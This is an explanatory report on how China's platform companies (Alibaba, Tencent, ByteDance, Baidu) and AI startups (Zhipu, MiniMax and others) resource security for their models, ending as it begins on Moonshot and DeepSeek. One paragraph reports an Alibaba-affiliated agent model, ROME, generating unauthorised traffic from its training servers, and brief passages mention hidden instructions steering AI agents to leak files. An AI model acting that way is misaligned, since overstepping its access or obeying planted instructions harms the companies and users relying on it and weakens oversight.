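# Security resources at China's big technology companies and at its AI startups

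## The companies and what counts as security resourcing

Security resourcing is the people, money, tools and infrastructure that a company devotes to protecting its systems, data and models from attackers and from insiders. Chinese developers of large AI models start from two very different positions. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu are platform companies, meaning large internet groups that ran online shops, messaging, video or search for years before they trained a chatbot. Each also has its own cloud business. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad) and MiniMax are startups, young firms whose main work is developing models.

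An AI team inside a platform company can use the staff login systems, network monitoring and guarded data centres that the company already pays for. A startup has to hire its own security staff, rent protection from a cloud provider or do without. People who follow the American industry describe a similar split between Google and the independent laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison may well fit China, but it is hard to check because Chinese companies publish little about their security, and much of what they do publish uses the word *anquan*, which means both security and safety.

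### The eight companies

Of the eight companies, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed and so must publish accounts. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot are private and do not have to.

Alibaba runs the Taobao and Tmall shopping sites and develops the Qwen models. It had 131,462 employees at the end of March 2026, and its cloud group's revenue for the financial year ending that month was RMB158.1 billion, up 34% from the year before (Alibaba, 2026). Growth has since sped up, with Alibaba (2026) reporting a 53% rise in revenue from AI cloud and computing services for the quarter to September.

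Tencent, the owner of WeChat and a large games publisher, had 115,927 employees at the end of June 2026. It reported capital spending of RMB81.4 billion for the third quarter, more than six times the figure a year earlier, in its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). Baidu, the search company behind the ERNIE models, is smaller. Baidu (2026) reported that its research and development costs fell 8% in 2025, to RMB20.4 billion, because it spent less on personnel.

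For ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, outsiders have to make do with market figures. Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) credits its Doubao assistant with 172 million monthly users in December 2025. It gives ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, 37.5% of the Chinese market for AI models sold as an online service in the first half of that year. (Both numbers come from a machine-written digest that Caixin attaches to the story, so they deserve a little less trust than the article itself.)

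The startups Zhipu and MiniMax applied to list in Hong Kong in December 2025 and now trade there. MiniMax said in its draft prospectus that it was applying under a chapter of the exchange's rules for specialist technology companies because it could not meet the ordinary financial tests.

| Company | Main models | Where its shares trade | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | New York, Hong Kong | RMB1,023.7 billion, year to March 2026 |
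| Tencent | Hy | Hong Kong | RMB608.6 billion, January to September 2026 |
| Baidu | ERNIE | New York (Nasdaq), Hong Kong | RMB129.1 billion, 2025 |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Private | No public accounts |
| Zhipu | GLM | Hong Kong | RMB191 million, January to June 2025 (Caixin) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M series, Hailuo | Hong Kong | US$53.4 million, January to September 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Private | No public accounts |
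| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Private | No public accounts |

Alibaba takes in roughly as much revenue in three hours as MiniMax did in nine months. The figures for MiniMax and Zhipu predate their listings and probably understate their current revenue, since MiniMax's had nearly tripled from the same months of 2024. Revenue is also a poor guide to what a startup can spend. Zhipu lost RMB2.36 billion in a half-year when its revenue was RMB191 million, according to Caixin's digest, so most of its budget came from investors. The loss may overstate its spending, because losses at companies preparing to list can include revaluations of preferred shares, which use no cash. Even so, nothing suggests that investors' money brings a startup close to a platform company's scale.

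### What there is to protect

An AI developer's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without doing the computing needed to train it. But several of these companies have already made some of their weights public, so nobody needs to steal those. MiniMax describes its M1 model as open source, and Caixin describes MiniMax's M2 and Moonshot's K2 the same way. MiniMax also licenses models to business customers who run them on their own systems, so copies leave the company under contract.

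This shifts the target to models that remain secret because they are still in training, awaiting release or kept private. Alibaba had one in September 2026, when it said that its next model, Qwen 4, was in training, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Training code, meaning the software, settings and data recipes that produce a model, is a separate secret. An open release usually leaves most of it out, and it may be worth more to a competitor than the finished weights because it also helps with the next model.

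A small AI company can still hold a lot of user data. By September 2025 MiniMax counted 212 million cumulative users of its consumer products, a figure that includes activated devices and so counts some people more than once. About 147 million of them had used Talkie or its Chinese version Xingye, where people talk with emotionally responsive virtual characters. Those conversations can be very private. At the platform companies, more of the risk comes from links between products. Alibaba's new AI tool for merchants connects directly to Taobao and Tmall data, so a security flaw in the tool could also put a merchant's shop at risk.

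The last area is the running service, meaning the computers and software that answer requests. An attacker can knock it offline, steal customers' access keys or use the company's expensive chips for free. MiniMax sets up dedicated pools of computing for some business customers, and each pool needs to be isolated from the others.

### What an outsider can observe

Security resourcing shows up in four places: staff, spending, the controls a company has in place, and protection that others supply.

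Staff means people whose job is to defend the company. Keeping one analyst on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or five or six after allowing for holidays and sickness. That number is the same at a firm of 300 people as at a firm of 130,000, so a startup could devote a larger share of its employees to security than Alibaba does and still have too few to keep one analyst on watch at all times.

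Security spending is the hardest part to see, even at listed companies. Alibaba divides its costs into cost of revenue, product development, sales and marketing, general and administrative expenses, and amortisation. Tencent and Baidu use similar headings, and none of them is specific to security. A group's security engineers could be counted under product development, its office security under administration, and the defence of its cloud under cost of revenue. Alibaba also keeps some costs of corporate functions out of its business segments, so the cost of a shared security department might not appear in the results of the unit that benefits from it.

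Controls are the security measures themselves, such as logins that require a second factor, training clusters that ordinary staff cannot reach, records of who copied which file, and offices that pay outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. Companies often describe their controls, but an outside audit or a researcher's finding is better evidence that a control works. A company's own description may only show that someone wrote a policy.

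An AI team or company can get security from others in two main ways. Inherited security comes from a parent company that already runs it. Rented security comes from a cloud provider as part of the service a company buys. A startup with no security department may still have a good deal of rented security, so counting only its own staff would understate its protection.

### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "security" and "safety". In AI, English speakers usually use "security" for stopping an attacker from stealing a model and "safety" for stopping the model from doing harm. A Chinese company can use *anquan* for both, and also for removing illegal posts from a video app. The word next to *anquan* helps show which meaning is intended, though not always.

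| Term | Literal meaning | Usual work | Security resourcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 网络安全 (*wangluo anquan*) | Network security | Keeping intruders out of networks and servers | Yes |
| 数据安全 (*shuju anquan*) | Data security | Controlling access to data, preventing leaks | Yes |
| 信息安全 (*xinxi anquan*) | Information security | Often the same as above, but sometimes reviewing posts | Depends on the duties |
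| 内容安全 (*neirong anquan*) | Content safety | Finding and removing banned or harmful material | No |
| 模型安全 (*moxing anquan*) | Model safety or security | Anything from guarding weights to training refusals | Depends on the duties |
| 安全对齐 (*anquan duiqi*) | Safety alignment | Training a model to refuse harmful requests | No |

A workable rule is to classify a team by its duties rather than its name. Work counts as security resourcing if it keeps somebody from taking, altering or shutting down something that belongs to the company or its users. Controlling what a model or its users say does not count. Work against prompt-based attacks on models can fall into either category. Stopping a chatbot from giving out a bomb recipe is safety work, while stopping a hidden instruction on a web page from making an AI agent send a user's files to a stranger is security work, even if the same engineers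 do both. If a document names a team without describing its duties, the team's figure belongs in neither category.

Counting all *anquan* staff as security staff tends to exaggerate the gap between big technology companies and startups, because platform companies host enormous amounts of user content and need many people to review it. If a video company announces 3,000 *anquan* staff and 2,500 of them review uploaded clips, it has 500 security staff. That is still a large department, but the announced figure is six times as high. Startups with a chatbot also need content review, but less of it.

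### The claim and what would test it

The idea that China's platform companies protect their AI better than its startups do assumes that the platform companies have more security resources, that those resources reach their AI teams, and that the startups cannot make up the difference by other means. Any of these three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

Platform companies almost certainly have more security resources in total than AI startups, because they are larger. It is unclear how much of that lead remains after excluding content reviewers and the staff who build security products for cloud customers, since those staff protect the customers and not the company. Named departments, staff counts that specify duties, and long-running programmes that reward outside researchers would support the claim that platform companies have a substantial lead. That claim would be much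 weaker if the remaining teams were small, or if a startup had as many people protecting its models as a platform company has protecting its own.

The claim that the resources reach the AI teams is probably the one of the three that outsiders most often take for granted. An AI laboratory in a big group may want its own computing cluster and fewer of the delays that security departments cause. Reorganisations also make it harder to tell which controls apply. Alibaba formed a consumer business group around Qwen in December 2025, Caixin reported, and by November 2026 it had reorganised again into four units, with AI cloud services in one and AI model applications in another, according to The Straits Times. An organisation chart doesn't show which unit's controls apply to the people training Qwen. Better evidence that the resources reach them would be AI staff using the group's logins, group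 monitoring that covers the training clusters, or a vulnerability programme that accepts reports about the AI products. Evidence against would be exemptions for AI teams, or an insider on one of those teams doing damage that the group's controls failed to stop.

Tencent is spending more on AI, but its published accounts don't show whether it is also spending more on protecting it. Its general and administrative expenses, which include research and development, rose 29% in the third quarter of 2026, largely to upgrade the Hy models and build AI features. Excluding research and development, they rose 2%, which Tencent presents as restraint on costs unrelated to AI. If Tencent counts its security staff under research and development, their budget may have grown with the rest of that spending. If it counts them elsewhere in general and administrative expenses, they are covering far more computing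 equipment with little more money.

The claim about startups depends on how much protection they can get without building it themselves. Evidence for the claim would include cloud contracts that leave logins, code and configuration to the customer, breaches that began in those areas, and startups with no one assigned to secure them. But a startup has fewer employees to trick and fewer old systems to patch, and if it publishes its weights, it has less to lose from theft. It may also rent its servers from Alibaba or Tencent, in which case the data centre's guards, and perhaps some of its monitoring, also protect the platform company's own models. If such a startup added strict access rules and a handful of good engineers, its security might be close enough to a platform company's that the difference in headcount would matter little.

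## Security departments at Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, and how they reach the AI teams

Alibaba and Tencent describe their security mostly in yearly sustainability reports. These cover which committees are in charge, which rules staff must follow and how fast somebody must respond to an attack. Neither company's cybersecurity chapter gives the number of security staff, the security budget or the total paid to outside researchers. The chapters mostly concern the whole group or its cloud business and hardly mention the people who train Qwen or Hy, so much of what outsiders believe about the protection of those teams is inferred from group-wide practices.

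### Tencent

Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026) describes three levels of security organisation. At the top, an Information Security Decision-Making Committee of senior executives plans strategy and allocates resources. Below it, a Security Technology Committee meets every month, coordinates work between departments and passes critical matters up. The third level is a set of joint task forces against "illicit and grey market activities", which in China usually means fraud rings, fake accounts and the trade in stolen data. Their work protects WeChat's users more directly than it protects an AI model. Tencent must also have engineers who patch servers and monitor networks, but it refers to them only as its "security teams".

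The deadlines it sets for those teams are more informative. They have to contain an intrusion within 30 minutes and fix a critical vulnerability within two hours, or an ordinary one within three days. If an attacker floods a service with traffic to knock it offline, they have to start restoring it within three minutes. These are internal rules, and Tencent doesn't disclose how often its teams meet them. Still, a two-hour deadline is only realistic if someone on every shift understands the affected system and has permission to change it. Judging by the rules and the number of products Tencent has, that probably means at least hundreds of people, but this is a guess.

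Outside researchers report vulnerabilities to the Tencent Security Response Centre, which rewards them with money and public recognition. Tencent gives no total for the rewards. Employees can start the emergency procedure directly by messaging the centre's account on WeCom, Tencent's workplace messaging app.

Tencent reports that more than 61,000 employees across the group took part in information security and privacy training in 2025. That is only about half of its workforce, although Tencent also describes basic security courses as mandatory for everyone. Perhaps the count leaves out the basic course, or subsidiaries with their own programmes. It includes everyone who attended a course, and very few of them will have security jobs.

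Tencent also pays for security research. Its Keen Security Lab became known abroad in 2016, when its researchers took control of a Tesla car remotely. A startup could hardly afford a team like that. The lab's search for flaws in other companies' cars and phones adds to Tencent's expertise, but the lab does not necessarily spend any time on Tencent's own AI models.

The nearest thing to a formal link with the AI teams is the AI Technical Committee, which brings together the technical leads for AI from Tencent's business groups. Its duties include "security assessments and governance on AI projects", but *anquan* is ambiguous here too, and the Chinese phrase could just as well mean safety assessments. The committee's working groups deal with AI evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms, which sounds more like safety. Its members also run AI work themselves, so its assessments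 are not the same as inspections by the security department. Tencent's threat intelligence system looks for attacks specific to AI, and the compulsory training covers AI security, but neither is much evidence of who guards the clusters where Hy is trained.

### Alibaba

Alibaba's arrangements for the year to March 2026 are easier to connect with AI. According to its *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026), cybersecurity and data security staff report directly to the board's Compliance and Risk Committee. An independent director chairs that committee, as Alibaba's *Standardizing Corporate Governance* explains, and a management committee on risk reports to it every quarter. Below the management committee is a working group of the heads of risk management from all the businesses. On paper, security staff can therefore raise a concern with the board without going through the executives whose products it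 might delay.

Technology ethics, which includes most of Alibaba's AI governance, has a separate reporting line that ends at a committee on sustainability. Security and safety, both called *anquan* in Chinese, therefore have separate bosses. Alibaba's new group-wide rules on the security of AI technology appear among its ethics policies, but its cybersecurity inspectors enforce them. During the year these inspectors examined the AI risks in each business's offices and live systems, checked whether staff were following the rules, and asked for improvements. They have finished inspecting the main businesses, which Alibaba doesn't name but which presumably include Qwen.

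Alibaba Cloud has an in-house attack team that studies new techniques and simulates break-ins on AI infrastructure. Its security experts review the design of each new cloud product, including how it separates customers' data, and a design they reject cannot go ahead. Both practices belong to the cloud business, so they help the Qwen team to the extent that it trains on the same infrastructure. That seems likely, but Alibaba doesn't say so either.

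Like Tencent, Alibaba pays outside researchers who find vulnerabilities and does not publish a total. In the same year it held its first global AI security challenge, in which more than 3,000 participants ran tens of thousands of attack and defence tests. The organisers were interested in weaknesses in models, risks in real applications, and how well Alibaba's guardrail products withstand attacks. The challenge was partly safety work and partly a way to improve products that Alibaba sells.

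Some other facts about Alibaba's security could be misread. Alibaba completed more than 2,800 emergency drills in the year, but only nine were for cybersecurity. The rest covered the wide range of other risks faced by a group with warehouses and delivery riders. Alibaba Cloud received the top score on all seven measures in an assessment of Chinese cloud providers' security by the market research firm IDC, but that assessment concerns what the cloud offers its customers. Alibaba's *Business integrity* mentions that Qwen was among the first models certified at the enhanced level under a national standard whose official title begins with "cybersecurity technology". The standard deals largely with whether training data and a model's answers are lawful and harmless, so the certificate is weak evidence about who can copy Qwen's weights.

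| Disclosed figure | Company and period | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions contained within 30 minutes, critical flaws fixed within 2 hours (required, not measured) | Tencent, 2025 | Group |
| Over 61,000 employees trained in security and privacy | Tencent, 2025 | Group |
| Outside audit of security controls every 6 months | Tencent, 2025 | Cloud business |
| 9 cybersecurity drills | Alibaba, year to March 2026 | Group |
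| 12 specialist training sessions for security staff, lawyers, developers and others | Alibaba, year to March 2026 | Group |
| Over 4.15 million visits to an internal security help site | Alibaba, year to March 2026 | Group and partner companies' staff |

None of these figures covers an AI team alone.

### ByteDance and Baidu

ByteDance and Baidu also run security response centres, and their basic controls are probably similar to those of Alibaba and Tencent. Their cloud customers expect audits, and ByteDance in particular holds data on an enormous number of people. But this is an inference from the companies' similarities, so it supports only the broad claim that ByteDance and Baidu both have sizeable security departments.

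Baidu spent less on research and development personnel in 2025, and the savings may have come partly from security engineers. Because Baidu is listed in the United States, its annual report has to describe how it manages cybersecurity risk and who oversees it. The American rule doesn't require a headcount or a budget, so that description wouldn't show whether the savings included security engineers.

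For ByteDance, the most useful public evidence about security around model training comes from an incident in 2024, described below.

### From login to incident response

An AI team could easily have some of its parent group's security protections and lack others, so it is easiest to judge them one control at a time. The example here is an engineer working on Qwen, but the same steps apply to Doubao, Hy or ERNIE, although the names of the systems differ.

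| Step | What the group documents | Does it reach an AI team? |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Identity checks and records of user behaviour (Alibaba, Tencent) | Assumed |
| Managed laptop | Attack detection and leak prevention on devices (Alibaba) | Assumed |
| Code repository | Security scans of cloud products' code (Alibaba Cloud) | Assumed |
| Training cluster | Simulated break-ins on AI infrastructure (Alibaba Cloud) | Partly confirmed, no team named |
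| Storage of weights | Encryption, access limits and backups for stored data (Alibaba) | Assumed |
| Monitoring | Continuous monitoring of systems (Alibaba, Tencent) | Confirmed for one team at Alibaba |
| Incident response | Written procedures (Alibaba), with deadlines at Tencent | Assumed |

The engineer starts by logging in. A large company usually gives each employee one account for email, code and servers, so closing it when somebody leaves ends all their access at once. Tencent goes further with a "zero trust" design, which checks the user and the device at every access request, even from inside the office network. This makes a stolen password much less useful to an attacker. The assumption that AI teams use the company's login system is probably the safest in the table, since they gain very little from building their own.

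Alibaba installs software on laptops and other staff devices that detects attacks, responds to them and blocks data leaks. It also checks whether a device may join the network. These controls matter a lot for training code, because the code behind a model can be small enough to attach to an email, and a thief could steal it without going near the guarded data centre. Most of this protection is lost if researchers may use their own machines or have administrator rights that let them switch off the software.

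The assumption is weaker for code repositories. Alibaba Cloud makes its developers follow security rules, scans their code automatically during testing and checks for exposed passwords before release. It designed that process for products with a launch date, but research code may never launch. A researcher may change it several times a day, copy parts of it from a public project and abandon it after a week, and nobody would want a security expert to approve each version. Alibaba also reviews its suppliers and the software it buys, but AI researchers rely heavily on free packages.

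Staff may have to reach the servers through a bastion host, a guarded machine that serves as the single way in and can record what each person does there. Alibaba lists bastion hosts among its standard defences. On a training cluster, the engineer then submits a job, and a scheduler assigns it to some of the chips. The cluster's administrators set permissions that determine what the job can access. If many researchers share a storage area or an account, one person's job can read or overwrite another's files without breaking any rule the system enforces. A penetration test that simulates outside attackers might miss this, because the problem only appears once someone has legitimate access.

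Model weights sit on that same storage. A training program saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of computing. As a result, an unreleased model usually exists in many copies before it is finished. Alibaba encrypts stored data, limits access to it and backs up business data at least every seven days. Backups protect against deletion, but each backup of a secret model is another copy to guard. Alibaba's rules also require its ethics reviewers to examine model weights before the company makes them public, because nobody can trace or recall them afterwards. Alibaba has published less about how it guards weights it doesn't plan to release.

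Monitoring can catch transfers that access rules fail to block. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, and sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes roughly 22 hours. A transfer that long is easy to see if somebody is watching the traffic that leaves the cluster. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team on an agent model called ROME, reports that the team first learned of unauthorised traffic from its own training servers through an alert from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall. This is the best documented case of protection for an AI team at a platform company, but it is limited evidence that such teams inherit security from their parent companies, because cloud providers also sell firewalls to ordinary customers and a startup may be able to rent the same protection.

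When an alert at Alibaba turns out to be a data security incident, it goes to a team of data security, legal and risk staff from the group and the business involved. They follow a plan written in advance and afterwards look for the cause. To practise recovery, Alibaba physically cut the network connection to whole buildings at its main data centres in Zhangbei and Nantong in the year to March 2026, and its services were back within minutes. This preparation would help a training run if a building lost its connection, but it wouldn't help much after a theft, since restoring a system does nothing about the stolen copy. Investigators could limit the damage from a theft by working out what was taken and by whom.

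### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern whom it accused of sabotaging the training of AI models. The public heard about it in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had seriously damaged the company's large language model. According to eWeek, some people claimed that he had tampered with thousands of GPUs, the expensive chips used for training, and that the losses exceeded $10 million. Some also speculated that he had damaged Doubao.

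ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with model training, Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages*. In a statement to the BBC, it denied the reported scale of the damage. It added that the intern had worked in the advertising technology team and had no experience with its AI Lab.

In November ByteDance sued a former doctoral intern surnamed Tian in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) gives the fullest version of the company's case. ByteDance alleges that Tian tampered with code during June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. It claims that this interfered with a research project in the commercialisation technology team, which builds its advertising systems, but did not harm any official project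 or other business. ByteDance asked for RMB 8 million (about $1.1 million) in damages, RMB 20,000 for expenses and a public apology. Xu's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (2024) lists the same demands.

Lawsuits between Chinese companies and their employees are common, but suing an intern, and for so much money, is unusual, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). ByteDance declined to comment on the suit. The details became public through reports on the filing in Chinese outlets, including Southern Metropolis Daily and Legal Weekly.

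What the intern did and how much damage it caused remain in dispute. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the Haidian court had accepted the civil suit, meaning that it had agreed to hear the claim but had not yet ruled on it. The dates, method and motive all come from ByteDance. The company's claim for RMB 8 million is about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million. This fits its account better than the rumours, but a plaintiff may ask only for what it thinks it can prove, and a company that sells AI services has an obvious reason to play down an attack on its own training. ByteDance's two positions are compatible, though, because sabotage of a research project could waste millions of yuan in computing and salaries without affecting any finished product.

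Even the company's own version shows a weakness in inherited security. If it is right, an intern interfered with model training from June into July at a company with every kind of security department. Most of the controls in the previous section would not have stopped him, because he had a valid account and presumably an approved laptop and permission to run jobs. Sabotage of training is also unusually hard to detect. Training runs often fail or disappoint for innocent reasons, and a small change that spoils the results looks much like an ordinary bug. The colleagues affected might spend weeks looking for the mistake in their own code.

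The controls that help against this are more routine and closer to the research. A second person can review changes to shared code. Administrators can set permissions so that one researcher's job can't alter another's files, and keep logs that tie each change to a named person. ByteDance apparently had something like these logs, since it identified a suspect and was confident enough to dismiss him and go to court. The length of the alleged tampering suggests that code review and file permissions were missing or easy to get around on that project.

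The case also shows that looking only at a company's AI team can miss models being trained elsewhere. ByteDance stressed, as if to reassure people, that the intern had nothing to do with its AI Lab, but the advertising side was training models too and may have had fewer people checking how it did so. A platform company can protect its best-known model carefully and still have other training projects, with valuable code and many expensive chips, in departments whose main business is something else.

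Platform companies have staff who investigate dishonest insiders, which is an advantage over a startup. Tencent's anti-fraud department investigated more than 70 cases in 2025, which led the company to dismiss more than 90 people. Alibaba referred 37 cases of employee corruption to the judicial authorities in the year to March 2026. These investigators mainly pursue bribes and kickbacks, though, and may not know how to recognize a poisoned training run. Alibaba also requires interns in technical posts, along with permanent and contract staff, to pass a yearly certification on its security "red lines". That should reduce careless mistakes, but it won't stop an intern who intends to break the rules.

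### Where inherited security breaks

Besides insiders with valid access, the group's protection might fail to reach an AI team in three other places. There is less public evidence about these.

Exemptions from standard security controls are the most plausible possibility. AI researchers want new software the day it comes out, administrator rights on their machines and fast transfers of large files between clusters, all of which conflict with standard controls. When the group is racing to release better models, the head of an AI laboratory is well placed to win an exemption. Alibaba and Tencent would be unlikely to announce one, so its absence from a sustainability report means little. Alibaba's recent inspections give a slight hint. The company had been releasing Qwen models since 2023 but only wrote its AI security rules in the year to March 2026, and inspectors then asked the businesses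 for improvements. For the first few years, the Qwen team probably worked under general rules written for shops and payment systems, though it may have followed them carefully.

New computing clusters can also end up outside the standard system. When a company adds computing capacity very quickly, engineers are under pressure to start training as soon as the chips work, and they may put off connecting a cluster to the group's logins, logging and monitoring. Tencent may well have faced that pressure when its capital spending surged in 2026. It had also created separate departments for large language models and for multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) in May 2025, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. A new department has to work out which existing controls apply to it and make someone responsible for applying them. Tencent and Alibaba both run some data centres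 of their own and lease others, where the guards may work for the landlord. Neither company has said which type of building holds its training clusters.

The last problem is that many of a platform company's security staff work on security for its customers. Tencent describes its security technology as protecting "both our own operations and the businesses of Tencent Cloud customers", and many of its certificates and audits belong to the cloud business.

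This overlap can also help the AI team. If Qwen trains on Alibaba Cloud, the staff who monitor the cloud for paying customers also monitor Qwen's servers, and they have strong commercial reasons to do it well. In that case, Alibaba's cloud engineers may protect the Qwen team better than the group's corporate security department does. But the cloud engineers can't easily tell whether the person submitting a training job should be running it, or whether a code change was made in good faith. Judging that requires people who work with the AI team and understand what it is doing, and neither Alibaba nor Tencent has disclosed how many of its security staff work this way.

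## Security staff and controls at Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek

At a startup, the people who build models make up much of the company, so whoever looks after security probably knows them and may sit in the same room. It is therefore clearer than at a big technology group that security covers the AI team, but there may be too few security staff to deal with more than the most urgent problems. Zhipu and MiniMax have described their security arrangements to investors since applying to list in Hong Kong, but neither has said how many security staff it has. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish no accounts, so outsiders have relied on their job advertisements.

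### Zhipu

In its December 2025 prospectus, Zhipu said it had a data security team and a committee for cybersecurity and data compliance, but it didn't give the team's size. Administrators reach its servers through bastion hosts, the same kind of guarded gateway Alibaba uses. Under the principle of least privilege, each account can reach only what its holder needs for the job.

On paper, this is close to what a platform company has, but least privilege is harder to maintain in a small laboratory. An engineer at Alibaba may only maintain storage and so need only a narrow account. At a startup, one person might prepare training data, launch training runs and repair the public chatbot. Even if Zhipu follows its rule faithfully, an account that allows all of that can reach a large part of the company, which makes it more useful to a thief.

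Zhipu also holds certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 27701, which extends it to personal data. To be certified, a company has to identify its risks, choose controls, make people responsible for them and check regularly that they work. Outside auditors confirm that this system exists and that staff follow it, but they don't normally try to break in. The company chooses which offices and activities the certificate covers. If Zhipu's certificates cover only the service it sells to businesses, they are no evidence about who can copy an unreleased model.

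Zhipu's customers may be the main reason it has these certificates. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that 73.7% of Zhipu's 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. Some of Zhipu's advertisements name government institutions and state-owned energy and finance companies as target clients, and such buyers often ask for certificates before signing a contract.

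Installing and repairing models on customers' systems creates a risk that a chatbot company doesn't have, because Zhipu's engineers may need logins to those systems. An attacker who wants to break into a bank or a power company could then try Zhipu first, since it is probably the easier target. Zhipu's security staff would have to protect those logins as well as the company's own secrets.

Zhipu reported no material security incident. Companies decide for themselves what is material and can report only what they notice. A small team that rarely checks its logs will find fewer intrusions than a large one, so a clean record is weaker evidence of good security at a startup than at a company with analysts monitoring its systems around the clock.

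Zhipu's plans for investors' money include no item for security. It intended to spend about 70% of its listing proceeds on developing models and about 10% each on its online model platform, partnerships and investments, and general purposes. *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), published under the company's trading name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, reports that by 30 June 2026, less than six months after listing, Zhipu had spent over 93% of the HK$4.9 billion it raised.

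That announcement was for another sale of shares, intended to raise up to HK$31.4 billion, more than six times as much as the listing. Zhipu said the money would go to staff training in model development, cloud computing, repayment of related loans, improvements to the system that assigns computing jobs to chips, acquisitions and working capital. It didn't mention security, but administrators can use the job-assignment system to control what a researcher's job may access, so some of the money could still improve security. Alibaba and Tencent don't list security separately in their accounts either. The size of the planned sale is better evidence than the missing security item, because it suggests that Zhipu could afford a serious security department.

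Zhipu's first sustainability report, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), covers information security under its own heading, separate from technology ethics. By June 2026 both Zhipu and MiniMax were preparing to sell shares in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Those listings may provide more detail, because prospectuses for Shanghai's technology board usually break down staff by function and list the projects that the new money will fund. The prospectuses might not separate security engineers from other technical staff, but they are more likely to give their number than the documents required for a Hong Kong listing.

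### MiniMax

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* includes the company's first sustainability report, which has a section on information security and privacy. MiniMax has teams for monitoring, finding vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. It has appointed data protection officers and also uses outside lawyers and cybersecurity professionals. The report doesn't give the number of people in any of these roles. MiniMax had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025, so the teams may be largely the same few engineers.

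MiniMax lists standard security controls. It encrypts data, limits access, audits operations, makes regular backups and trains employees in security awareness. It stores the data of users in mainland China separately from that of users abroad. It assesses cloud providers before using them, sets out their security responsibilities in contracts and has emergency plans for outages or breaches at those providers. The company reported no material data breach in 2025.

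Nearly all of this is about users' data, which is reasonable for a company that had served 236 million users by the end of 2025. MiniMax does not mention model weights or training code in the section. Its encryption and access controls may well cover them, but readers can learn little from the description about how MiniMax protects unreleased models.

MiniMax divides responsibility for risk among three groups. Business teams look for risks in their daily work, the legal team designs and coordinates the system, and internal auditors check it. Legal staff collect information about risks through interviews and questionnaires. This is a common arrangement and probably works well for contracts and licences. It works less well for technical mistakes, because an engineer who has accidentally left a storage folder open to the internet won't know to mention it in a questionnaire. Finding such mistakes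 requires testing, which at MiniMax is the job of the people who look for vulnerabilities.

None of MiniMax's four senior managers has security as a main job. They are the founder, Yan Junjie, who is both chief executive and chief technology officer; the president, Yun Yeyi; and the leaders of language-model and visual-model research. The only director whose biography mentions a security company is Chen Yingjie, an Alibaba investment executive who sat on the board of the Chinese firm DBAPP Security until January 2024. MiniMax's list of principal risks covers losses, competition, copyright, flaws in or misuse of its models, and the cost of research, but not theft or intrusion.

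None of this proves neglect, since a security engineer at a company of MiniMax's size can talk directly to the founder. But if MiniMax's security staff wanted to delay a launch, the executives who want to launch would probably make the decision. Alibaba's security staff, by contrast, have a formal reporting line to a board committee that doesn't run any products.

MiniMax gives more detail about content review than about security monitoring. It runs a content monitoring system 24 hours a day, with automated checks and human reviewers. For security it mentions only "ongoing monitoring", which could mean staff on shift or automated alerts. It also groups content security, algorithm security, data security and ethics reviews as product security, but judging by the duties involved, only the data security work clearly counts as security resourcing.

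MiniMax also says that its own AI agents, which it calls "agent interns", support nearly 90% of its employees in software development, data analysis, recruitment and other work. An agent that helps with recruitment probably reads applicants' files, and one that helps with development needs access to code, so the company has to decide what each agent may read and change. If an agent has too much access, an instruction hidden in a document could make it act against the company. Agents could also help a small security team by reading logs or checking code, though MiniMax does not discuss agents in its information security section.

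Being small also makes some security work easier. Judging by MiniMax's figures for voluntary departures, roughly 35 employees left in 2025. One administrator could close their accounts by hand and notice if any of them had been copying files in their final week. Alibaba has so many departures that it needs automated systems and dedicated staff to do the same, and some accounts are bound to stay open too long.

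| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Data security team, with a committee for cybersecurity and data compliance | Teams for monitoring, vulnerabilities and incidents, data protection officers, outside specialists |
| Number of security staff | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Access controls | Bastion hosts, least privilege | Access limits, audits of operations |
| Certificates | ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 | None mentioned in the 2025 information security section |
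| Incidents | No material incident claimed | No material data breach claimed for 2025 |
| Security item in plans for listing proceeds | None | None |

### Moonshot and DeepSeek

A privacy policy is weak evidence of a private company's security, because it describes what the company does with users' data and a lawyer can write it without knowing how the training cluster works. A published address for reporting vulnerabilities is slightly better evidence, since somebody presumably reads the messages, and cash rewards for researchers require a budget. Job advertisements are useful too, because a company that wants the right applicants has to describe the actual work.

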